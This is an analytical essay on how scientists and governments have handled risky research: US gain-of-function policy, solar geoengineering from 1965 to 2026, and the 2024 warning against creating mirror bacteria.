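Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in agricultural trade. This condition matters because ordinary research on disease often involves one of the seven outcomes. Politicians who distrusted the expert system still kept most of the Fink committee's 2004 categories in the list of outcomes.

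Agencies cannot fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They can fund "potential" gain-of-function research, meaning work that could have one of those outcomes and consequences, if a review finds that it doesn't meet the stricter definition. They cannot fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Other risky research abroad needs an assessment of the threat and of local oversight. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves one of those foreign entities. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

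The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either gain-of-function category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the work, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a safety plan for a single national review body. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days where possible, or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national security work. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered.

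Unlike the 2017 panel, the new body must name its members and report publicly each year. It is less independent than its title, "independent third-party review body," suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and make the final decisions, and government officials sit on it. Britschgi reports that truly separate oversight would need an act of Congress.

Researchers who discover that their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report it may lose their current grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Institutions must also certify compliance to receive payment, and could face fraud claims if they lie. Laboratories without federal funding don't face these penalties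 and are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Neither appears to have been announced by early December, although an announcement may have attracted little notice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that research it has flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until both exist. In early September, the NIH's policy page still described that research as paused. Some of these projects have therefore been waiting since mid-2025 for a process to decide whether they are dangerous. The NIH has meanwhile drafted a wider safety policy to replace its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA.

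### Supporters and critics of the ban

The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, who believes this kind of research created the COVID-19 virus, has been the ban's most prominent supporter. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said such research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and that the public could now refuse the risk. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Announcement*, called the new policy a "paradigm shift" because it regulates research based on possible consequences rather than a fixed list of pathogens.

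Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. In 2024 she had argued that the laboratory work worrying policymakers was far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in nature. The American Society for Microbiology also warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

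Gronvall had made a similar complaint about the 2025 order, which she said banned all virology. Biosafety Now answered in an advocacy newsletter, *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, that even Imperiale considers these experiments a "really tiny part" of research on infectious diseases. That is true of the experiments Lipsitch wants to stop, but officials may stop others too. The 2025 list of suspended projects is a reason to take Gronvall's worry seriously. It also supports Ebright's worry that officials will miss the work that matters most.

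The benefits of this research remain as disputed as they were in 2014. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The policy doesn't avoid this dispute by announcing a ban, because a footnote to the definition requires reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to medicine against its possible harm. The Cambridge group and its critics disagreed over much the same judgement.

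### Lost trust, or a fight that nobody could have avoided?

The New Atlantis blames the experts for what happened to them, arguing that they treated a political question as a technical one, kept it among themselves, and had no public trust when they needed it. Laura Kahn, who researched science and security at Princeton, similarly accuses prominent virologists of making the laboratory hypothesis taboo instead of asking whether their own field might be responsible.

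There is good evidence for part of this. Critics had objected to the experiments years before the pandemic, so they weren't simply reacting to COVID-19. GAO, which has no stake in the origin dispute, also criticised the secrecy of the HHS reviews, and the new policy addresses this by requiring named reviewers and public reports. But some of the worst damage came from what scientists and officials said and withheld in 2020 and 2021, when the public was paying attention. They sounded more certain in public than they were in private, and the earlier years of obscurity didn't force them to do so.

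It is also plausible that a pandemic of disputed origin would have politicised any oversight system. The laboratory under suspicion was in China, whose government didn't cooperate, and no American review panel could have established what happened there. Opinion about the origin came to follow party loyalty. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that, the day after the White House released the new policy, Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to answer dozens of questions from a Republican-led Senate committee. Better record-keeping in 2017 would hardly have prevented that. The recombinant DNA scientists have a better reputation, but they never had to defend it after an epidemic began near one of their laboratories.

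The pandemic probably made the fight so large and so partisan. The NIH could say little in its own defense because of the earlier secrecy. If HHS had published its reasons for reviewing some grants and not others, people could at least have checked how it had classified the work in Wuhan.

Events in 2025 suggest that secrecy causes distrust even without a partisan divide. By then the NIH's leaders shared the critics' view of the research, yet critics soon accused the agency of protecting virologists. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised the agency on the new rules, said that officials were arguing behind closed doors about how much to let the public see. Nickels and Ebright are committed opponents of the research and might have distrusted anyone who allowed it to continue, but they had welcomed the new leadership a few months earlier.

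## Solar geoengineering, 1965 to 2026: reluctance to speak, then principles before experiments

The best-known method of solar geoengineering is to put sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight into space. Another is to spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter. Virologists argued about gain-of-function research in journals and committees for years, but most climate scientists who knew of solar geoengineering preferred not to discuss it. Many feared that talk of a cheap remedy would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The case therefore helps show what a profession loses by keeping quiet about a risk.

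### What reflecting sunlight would and wouldn't do

Volcanoes provide the main evidence that the sulphur method would work. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere in June 1991, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5°C cooler the following year. Crutzen's *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006) used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur would be needed. Six months after the eruption, some 6 million tonnes were still aloft, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Doubling carbon dioxide has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, so cancelling it would take about 5.3 million tonnes aloft (4 ÷ 0.75).

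The particles last one to two years in the stratosphere, compared with about a week lower down, so maintaining the layer would take between 2.7 and 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur a year. At the price Crutzen used, $25 billion per million tonnes, this would cost roughly $65 billion to $130 billion a year. Korzekwa's much lower figure, $1 billion to $10 billion, comes from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study by Jeffrey Heninger.

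The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists the main drawbacks of solar geoengineering. Reflecting sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans. Some models suggest that sulphur particles would reduce rainfall in the Asian and African monsoons, and the particles could also damage the ozone layer. If a long-running programme stopped suddenly, the world could warm by several degrees Fahrenheit per decade, much faster than if the programme had never started. Small outdoor tests can show how particles or clouds behave, but a test of the effect on the global climate would have to be at least a tenth the size of full deployment. A small experiment therefore can't establish that deployment would be safe, and opponents usually worry more about where it might lead than about the experiment itself.

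They also worry about *moral hazard*, an insurance term that people often misuse, according to Milken Institute Review's *Geoengineering*. Strictly, it means that someone protected from the consequences of a risk has less reason to guard against it. In this case, governments may cut emissions less if they expect to be able to rely on geoengineering. In 2009 a group of British academics told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that research had this effect, but this was weak reassurance because few people had heard of the research. Heninger points out that governments weren't cutting emissions as a rational planner would anyway, so it is hard to say how a new option would change their behaviour.

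### Forty years of reports and few studies

In November 1965, the first report to warn a US president about carbon dioxide also proposed raising the Earth's reflectivity to compensate. The panel of science advisers who wrote it thought such countermeasures needed thorough study. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered sulphur injection in 1983 and judged it too uncertain, according to the political scientist Ina Möller in *Different Takes*, SRM360's collection of essays for the twentieth anniversary of Crutzen's paper.

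A National Academy of Sciences panel went into more detail in 1992. *Geoengineering*, a chapter of its report, concluded that engineers could probably build such systems at reasonable cost, but that nobody should use them without a broad understanding of the side effects, ethics and risks. The panel proposed starting with computer models, moving on to small experiments if the results were promising, and studying the next large volcanic eruption. It also suggested a possible safety rule of keeping any intervention within the range of natural variation.

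Anyone could read these reports, but Heninger finds that before 2006 researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007 and later coordinated an international comparison of geoengineering models, recalls that reading every paper ever published on the subject took him a couple of days. Gardiner (2010) writes in *Some Doubts about the Ethics of Intentionally Manipulating the Climate System* that for most of the previous thirty years there had been a wide consensus that manipulating the climate would be a bad idea. In *The Laureate as Public Intellectual*, Fahy (2023) cites one researcher's observation that atmospheric scientists readily described apocalyptic warming but refused to condone studies of what geoengineering might do.

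The taboo that many participants remember wasn't absolute. The journal *Climatic Change* published a special issue on geoengineering in the 1990s. In 1999 Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, began simulating a world with twice as much carbon dioxide and 1.8% less sunlight. In their simulations, the two effects on temperature largely cancelled out. Bala remembers Caldeira predicting that their paper would either be forgotten or be celebrated in the distant future. Some of the silence may have come from a lack of money and interest more than from fear of disapproval.

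Whatever caused the silence, it slowed research. In 2006 Crutzen recommended starting with models, running small atmospheric tests later and studying volcanoes closely, which was nearly the same programme the 1992 panel had proposed. By then he could name only one laboratory that had modelled the scheme.

A benefit is much harder to find. Carbon dioxide emissions rose both while scientists avoided the subject and after they took it up. By 2025 emissions were more than 25% above their 2006 level, SRM360 reports. There is no sign that keeping quiet helped reduce them, though they might have risen faster if politicians had heard about geoengineering in the 1990s.

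### The argument over Crutzen's essay

Crutzen had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer. His essay began with a dilemma about air pollution. Sulphur from burning fossil fuels contributes to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, but it also reflects sunlight and offsets some of the warming caused by greenhouse gases. Cleaning the air would therefore save lives but also warm the planet. A much smaller amount of sulphur, placed high enough that nobody would breathe it, might replace the lost cooling.

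He called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way" to resolve the dilemma and said that geoengineering must not excuse weak climate policy. But he thought that efforts to cut emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful" and that research on geoengineering "should not be tabooed".

Some scientists tried to stop the essay's publication. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that people had opposed publishing it even after peer review, for sincere but "not wholly scientific" reasons. The journal published it in August 2006 alongside commentaries by other scientists. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of the commentaries, counted six as critical.

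By then a ban would have achieved little. The New York Times had already covered the essay, as the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt noted in June in *Geo-engineering in vogue…* (2006). Schmidt warned in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur* that people who didn't want to do anything about greenhouse gases would "seize on an idea like this", which was the opponents' main worry. Printing the objections beside the essay at least let readers weigh them.

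Heninger treats the essay as a case of a high-status scientist breaking a taboo, and the number of papers did rise sharply afterwards. But he describes Crutzen as an editor of the journal. Stephen Schneider, who had also run the earlier special issue, was the editor who published the essay, so Crutzen needed an editor willing to publish him. Schneider thought Crutzen's reputation mattered more than the essay's content, saying, "The messenger was the message." Fahy supports this by noting that later discussion mostly ignored the essay's argument about air pollution.

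Möller doubts that one essay did so much. Interest was already growing in 2003 and 2004, when the US National Research Council, the Tyndall Centre in Britain and the US Defense Department held workshops or produced reports. She thinks this activity probably mattered at least as much, and that a Nobel laureate was a convenient person to credit for the growth afterwards. Fahy adds that some of the growth came from papers on removing carbon dioxide from the air, a different technology. The essay probably sped up a change that had already begun.

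### The Oxford Principles and the 2010 Asilomar meeting

Once scientists were discussing geoengineering openly, they began writing rules for it. Twelve academics in science, economics, law and social science wrote the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate*, published on 1 September 2009. They preferred carbon removal to reflecting sunlight, because removal addresses the cause of the warming. They also asked the British government to spend about £10 million a year on research for ten years, and proposed that the Society and its foreign partners develop a voluntary code of practice.

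A parliamentary committee then opened an inquiry into regulation. Five academics, two of whom had helped to write the Royal Society's report, answered on 10 December with Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues' *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (2009). Their five rules became known as the Oxford Principles:

1. **Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good.** Companies may take part, but public bodies should regulate the work in the public interest.
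2. **Public participation in geoengineering decision-making.** Wherever possible, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their consent beforehand.
3. **Disclosure of geoengineering research and open publication of results.** Researchers should reveal their plans and publish everything they find, including negative results.
4. **Independent assessment of impacts.** Somebody other than the researchers should assess environmental and social effects, including the risk of becoming locked into a technology.
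5. **Governance before deployment.** Nobody should decide on deployment until robust institutions are in place.

The memorandum also responded to those who preferred silence. It argued that avoiding research would not make governments less likely to use geoengineering in an emergency, but would leave them to choose a technique without knowing which was least risky.

The committee endorsed the principles in 2010, and the government then endorsed its report. This was quick for rules about a technology that hardly anyone was testing. But like the Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology, the principles initially required little sacrifice. They were also vague, as a *Nature* editorial complained in 2012. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (*The Oxford Principles*, 2013) replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because a machine that captures carbon needs different rules from an aerosol that crosses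 borders. They compared their principles to the rule against medical negligence, which is useful even though nobody can list every negligent act in advance. Researchers were to work out detailed protocols and show at each *stage gate* (a review before the next step of a project) how they had met all five principles.

In March 2010 scientists brought the principles to a meeting at Asilomar, a site they chose partly to recall the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The main organiser was the Climate Response Fund. Its head, Margaret Leinen, had been chief scientist of Climos, a company that hoped to make money by fertilising the ocean so that plankton would absorb carbon dioxide. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that opposes geoengineering, and its allies argued that people who might benefit from experiments shouldn't write the rules for them. They also objected that a self-selected group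 of mostly Western scientists had no right to speak for the rest of the world.

The biologists of 1975 also had an interest in their own research, but they had halted some of it before they met, a sacrifice the geoengineers had not matched. The Economist reported that the geoengineers' conference "generally endorsed" the Oxford Principles. The conference organisers also issued five recommendations of their own, but the National Research Council noted later that year that neither governments nor the relevant research institutions had formally adopted them.

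In 2010, meanwhile, the 193 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* describes as a de facto moratorium on climate-related geoengineering. That description is generous, because the decision allowed small scientific studies and contained no penalties, and the United States has never joined the convention.

### Three experiments and their opponents

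The first serious test of the principles was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project. In autumn 2011 its engineers planned to raise a balloon about a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose. They wanted to know how the hose would behave. The water couldn't have affected the climate.

SPICE had a stage gate, and social scientists had discussed the plan with small groups of the public beforehand. Most participants were willing to let the test go ahead, though many were uneasy about what it might lead to. The ETC Group and dozens of other organisations still asked the government to cancel it. They saw the hose as a first step towards deployment and feared it would weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations. The funders postponed the test to allow more consultation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson,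 called it off, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The rest of the research continued indoors.

SPICE shows that consulting the public early may not be enough. Volunteers in a discussion group can't speak for organised opponents, and the volunteers hadn't settled who would own the results. The people who drafted the first Oxford Principle had foreseen the patent problem and warned Parliament that intellectual property could create powerful vested interests.

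Harvard's SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was designed to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how the dust behaved. The team first wanted to test the balloon and its instruments, without any dust, over northern Sweden in June 2021. Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee, but the team had chosen the launch site before anybody consulted people in Sweden. In February the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people across the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled. They objected to the lack of consultation, the dangers of deployment and the possible effect on emission cuts. The advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had held proper discussions in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project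 in March 2024.

A balloon carrying no dust would have done the Saami no physical harm, but it could still have "affected" them if offence to cultural and moral beliefs counts as an effect. Rayner and colleagues had raised this question in 2013 and left it open. If only material effects count, the researchers could have gone ahead without the Saami's consent. Under the broader reading, the Saami had a strong claim to be heard, but so might many other people, and Rayner and colleagues recognised that this would make decisions harder to manage. The disagreement in Sweden was largely about which reading to use, and the principle couldn't settle it because it didn't specify which effects count.

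The next month, in April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to test whether their sprayer made particles of the right size for brightening clouds. City officials, who said they had learned of the experiment from a newspaper, stopped it in May and commissioned a review. The review found no significant health risk, but the council voted in June to end the experiment. Breakthrough Institute's *Yes, We Should Try to Control the Weather* describes supporters and opponents from around the world contacting the council, with each side predicting a catastrophe if it lost. Some residents complained that nobody had told them about the experiment.

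The city owned the site, but the organisers had asked for no public decision until the work was under way. That was an avoidable mistake, and it resembles Harvard's attempt in 1976 to slip a gene-splicing laboratory past Cambridge in a classified advertisement. Better consultation might have saved this experiment, but it is less likely to have saved the other two, because many of their opponents didn't want the technology developed at all.

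### Companies that didn't need permission

Researchers were abandoning tests that would have released water or nothing at all. Meanwhile, American entrepreneur Luke Iseman's company, Make Sunsets, launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, Mexico, in April 2022, hoping they would burst and cool the planet, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Iseman had no permission from the Mexican government, no independent assessment and no way of measuring the effect. The company went on to sell "cooling credits" to pay for further launches. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments.

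Iseman's balloons had a negligible physical effect. Even if each carried a kilogram of sulphur, it would take a billion balloons a year to deliver a million tonnes, and by Crutzen's figures that is less than half the amount needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. But Iseman had ignored nearly every Oxford Principle, and disapproval did him little harm, whereas a university scientist who did the same could lose grants, colleagues and the chance to publish.

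Stardust, a company founded in 2023 by Israeli scientists, is a more serious challenge. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to disperse it. It says it would deploy the particle only for governments. The first Oxford Principle allows for private contractors of this kind, so seeking a profit doesn't by itself violate the principle. The bigger problem is that when it raised the money, Stardust had not revealed what the particle was made of, so outside scientists couldn't check whether it was safe.

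The ethicist Clive Hamilton warned in Nature in 2013 that inventors had already taken out many patents on ways to alter the climate, and that unsupervised research was creating a lobby with a financial or professional interest in deployment.

Governments have responded in opposite ways. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are chemicals secretly sprayed on the public. In May 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. It required an environmental assessment and local consultation before any outdoor experiment could begin, so the programme resembles what the Oxford group asked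 for in 2009.

Many academics want governments to go further than regulating research. An open letter published in January 2022 called for an international *non-use agreement*, under which countries would not fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for the technology or deploy it. Its supporters argue that no institution could fairly control the global temperature, so setting conditions for research is a distraction. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* reaches a similar view of research from a very different starting point. It argues that activists exaggerate the damage from climate change, and questions whether there is a clear threshold at which an emergency technology would become necessary. Crutzen had suggested thresholds of 2°C of warming or 0.2°C per decade, but those are judgements about what people should tolerate.

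### What restraint achieved

Heninger gives two reasons for the lack of experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so the assessments that funders rely on don't recommend testing it and little money is available. Campaigners then stop the few experiments that are proposed. Without evidence from outdoor tests, large countries are unwilling to deploy the technology, even though he estimates that they could gain about $10 billion a year from it.

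The first part of this is convincing, and SCoPEx fits the second. The account of deployment is weaker. Heninger says that geoengineering is much less risky than letting climate change continue, but he also says that countries hold back because there hasn't been enough research to know that the risks are small. Governments may also have had little reason to hurry. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed a technology that acts within months or years while the damage from warming is still fairly low, but he thinks the lack of research needs explaining. Crutzen expected the research to take twenty years, so a government that waits for an emergency before starting it would be too late.

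Heninger also wrote in March 2023 that nobody was conducting outdoor experiments with stratospheric aerosols, although Make Sunsets had launched its first balloons eleven months earlier. The launches hardly count as experiments, since Iseman measured nothing, but they show a limit of the restraint Heninger describes. That restraint worked on people who needed grants, a university's approval or a good reputation among climate scientists. Teams that followed the principles more carefully also gave their opponents more chances to stop them.

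Some supporters of research conclude that startups entered the field because researchers held back. The timing gives this some support, since Make Sunsets began about a year after Harvard's flight was postponed and Stardust appeared the year after that. But Hamilton was already worried about private patents in 2013, and investors might have been even keener if universities had shown that the technology worked. The stronger complaint is that governments now have little independent evidence for judging a company's claims, as the Oxford group had warned.

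Restraint is an even less likely cause of the conspiracy theories. Belief in chemtrails spread in the late 1990s, when hardly anyone was studying geoengineering. Cancelling a university balloon flight won't reassure people who think secret spraying is already happening, and an open programme might not either. But if a city first learns of an experiment from a newspaper, these people can truthfully complain that the city wasn't told.

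## Mirror life: a warning prepared in private and published in 2024

For decades many climate scientists kept quiet about geoengineering, and few studied it. The biologists who now warn against mirror life also kept their worry private at first, but they spent almost three years investigating whether it was justified. In December 2024 they published their reasons and asked that nobody create mirror organisms.

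### Reversed molecules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

Nobody has made a mirror cell. Chemists can make mirror DNA, mirror proteins and some of the enzymes that copy mirror genes, but they can't yet make a mirror ribosome, the complicated structure that would build the cell's proteins. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell entirely from lifeless parts.

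Biologists fear mirror bacteria because organisms detect one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune receptors fit common bacterial molecules roughly as a glove fits a hand, so a reversed molecule would fit badly. The body can make antibodies against almost any shape, but it normally makes enough of them only after other parts of the immune system have detected an infection. Other animals and plants rely on similar receptors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria wouldn't kill mirror bacteria, because a mirror cell couldn't read their genes. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, calls the resistance to viruses "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). An escaped mirror bacterium might therefore spread through soil and water and infect many species, and nobody knows how to get rid of it afterwards.

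Other parts of the argument are less certain. James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists founded to work on the risk. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that some animals would probably have working defences, and that physical barriers might protect many plants.

### From an ignored letter to a working group

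Chemists at Purdue University raised the concern in 1992, after a team made the first mirror protein. They pointed out in a letter to *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. They urged anyone who wanted to synthesise life to consider this "in detail before getting started", as Smith (2025) reminded a workshop in *Opening remarks*. Hardly anyone followed up the letter, because mirror organisms seemed so far off.

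In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The foundation then awarded $3 million to a team intending to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

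Informal monitoring had failed to catch this risk. Glass told Ornes that chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building cells, while biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. A researcher could have known everybody in one of these fields and still missed the danger, which became clear only when people combined knowledge from both fields with immunology.

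It took an outside funder to get the question studied. Open Philanthropy began compiling research on catastrophic biological risks in about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist known for a method of spreading engineered genes through wild populations. Esvelt grew more worried as he read more.

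In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had opposed publishing the bird flu papers ten years earlier. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted when he got home.

Relman and Szostak then gathered a group to look for a convincing argument that mirror life would not be catastrophic. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first because antibodies can recognise almost anything. He changed his mind after looking more closely at how the body first detects an infection.

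The group also approached people who had wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant and was embarrassed not to have noticed the risk herself. Early in 2024, Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited Glass, who started "feeling ill" as they went through the arguments. By mid-2024, Glass and Szostak were leading a formal working group, and Smith had left another job to help coordinate it.

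In the months before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the main US science funders, the United Nations, and officials in Britain and Singapore. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were "trying to not blindside anybody". Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that, a few weeks before publication, Glass told the security committee of a synthetic biology consortium under embargo. The group used the temporary secrecy to look for errors.

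### What the 38 authors recommended

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) took up only three pages of *Science*. It appeared online on 12 December and in print on 20 December, and the detailed evidence was in the technical report. Its authors included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists, plant disease specialists and biosecurity experts. Sixteen belonged to national academies, and two, Szostak and Gregory Winter, had won Nobel Prizes. Smith recalled all of them arguing over the wording in a single Google Doc.

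Smith summarises their starting points for discussion:

- Nobody should create mirror bacteria, given current understanding.
- Work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.
- Researchers should study the risks openly, without moving closer to making mirror bacteria.
- Scientists and governments should consider how to govern the technologies that would come before mirror life.

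The large number of authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. The changes of mind are more persuasive, because Adamala and Glass had good reasons to hope the argument was wrong and knew enough to attack it.

Publication could also give somebody a dangerous idea, and Smith now worries most about people who might make mirror bacteria on purpose. The technical report's rationale for its release included the caveat that drawing attention to a threat isn't always the best way to reduce it. A commenter copied the rationale into the online discussion *Technical report on mirror bacteria*.

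Smith's main argument for publishing was that scientists were on course to make mirror life eventually, without realising what it might do. The 2019 grant supports this claim. But he also says that everyone who had publicly wanted to build mirror life joined the discussion and now opposes building it, so private persuasion might have been enough to stop the existing projects. Persuasion couldn't have reached researchers who took up the idea later, though, and governments could hardly have regulated the subject without explaining why.

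### The response since 2024

Ornes describes "a blaze of media attention" after the warning. But Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's embargoed briefing, told Zadeh she had expected a public outcry and was shocked when nobody really noticed. Both descriptions seem fair, since science journalists wrote about mirror life but no city council held hearings, as Cambridge's had in 1976.

Scientists responded more strongly. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar produced a call for governance to prevent mirror life, which 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed by April 2025. The call did not necessarily represent the view of the meeting, because the organisers published any statement that about 30 of the 300 participants backed (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

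More meetings took place in Paris and Manchester, and on 29 September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The British government concluded that people should be prevented from creating mirror life, and a German expert committee accepted the main points of the risk analysis. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned, in a passage Ireland quotes, that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" to build a mirror organism. None of this advice is binding, but the Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies said they wouldn't fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

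Some of these responses were less independent than they appear. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. So does Sloan, which made a 2024 grant for "scientist-led dialogues" (Sloan Foundation, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*). The Dialogues Fund sponsored the National Academies workshop. Smith gave the opening remarks there, but the sponsor didn't keep sceptics out. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas and one of the best-known critics of the warning, spoke on the panel of committee reflections (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

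The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. The Fink committee's 2004 categories didn't include them, so the 2024 warning is the most likely reason for the addition. CIDRAP reports that officials will only explore possible rules for privately funded research. The policy refers to organisms, so it may not cover a mirror ribosome unless reviewers decide that making one carries a substantial risk of leading to mirror life.

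### The dispute over ribosomes

Adamala and others would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, because they think the steps from there to a mirror cell could be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, disagrees. Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body than ordinary drugs because enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror ribosome might produce large mirror molecules more efficiently than chemists can. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, and considers a broad moratorium on early research premature.

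Smith concedes that a mirror ribosome isn't dangerous in itself, since it can't copy itself or evolve, and that nobody knows how close it would bring anyone to a living mirror cell. He thinks building the ribosome might make sense if the remaining steps to a cell are very hard. He is less impressed by the medical benefits, since most mirror drugs now in development are small enough to make without a ribosome. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard those remaining steps are, and scientists may not be able to find out without doing some of the research that Adamala wants to prevent.

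Ellington doubts the danger itself. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. Other sceptics point out that some sugar molecules called glycans already occur in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system can recognise both. They want experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

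Researchers can gather some evidence without making a mirror bacterium, because a chemical reaction and its mirror image work in the same way. For example, they can test whether a natural compound would poison a mirror bacterium by exposing an ordinary bacterium to the compound's mirror version. Smith says existing results of this kind suggest the environment would not be toxic enough to protect us. Researchers can also use this method to test some countermeasures, but not to study a whole infection, because there are no mirror animals to infect.

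Smith also defends acting before the evidence is complete. If mirror life turns out to be safe, scientists can resume the work, but they can't unlearn how to make it if it turns out to be deadly. That is a strong argument against building the organism, but a weaker one against making mirror ribosomes, because patients might go without useful drugs while the work is paused.

### Few people have had to give anything up

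The mirror-life case shows more clearly than any other in this comparison what a small group can do before the public notices a risk. The scientists investigated the risk, recruited the people best placed to challenge them and planned the disclosure as parts of one effort. They did this before any company had a product to defend or any laboratory had a working mirror organism. Paul Berg's committee, by contrast, had to ask colleagues to halt experiments they could already do. The mirror-life group also had money, famous members and a simple request, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from starting early.

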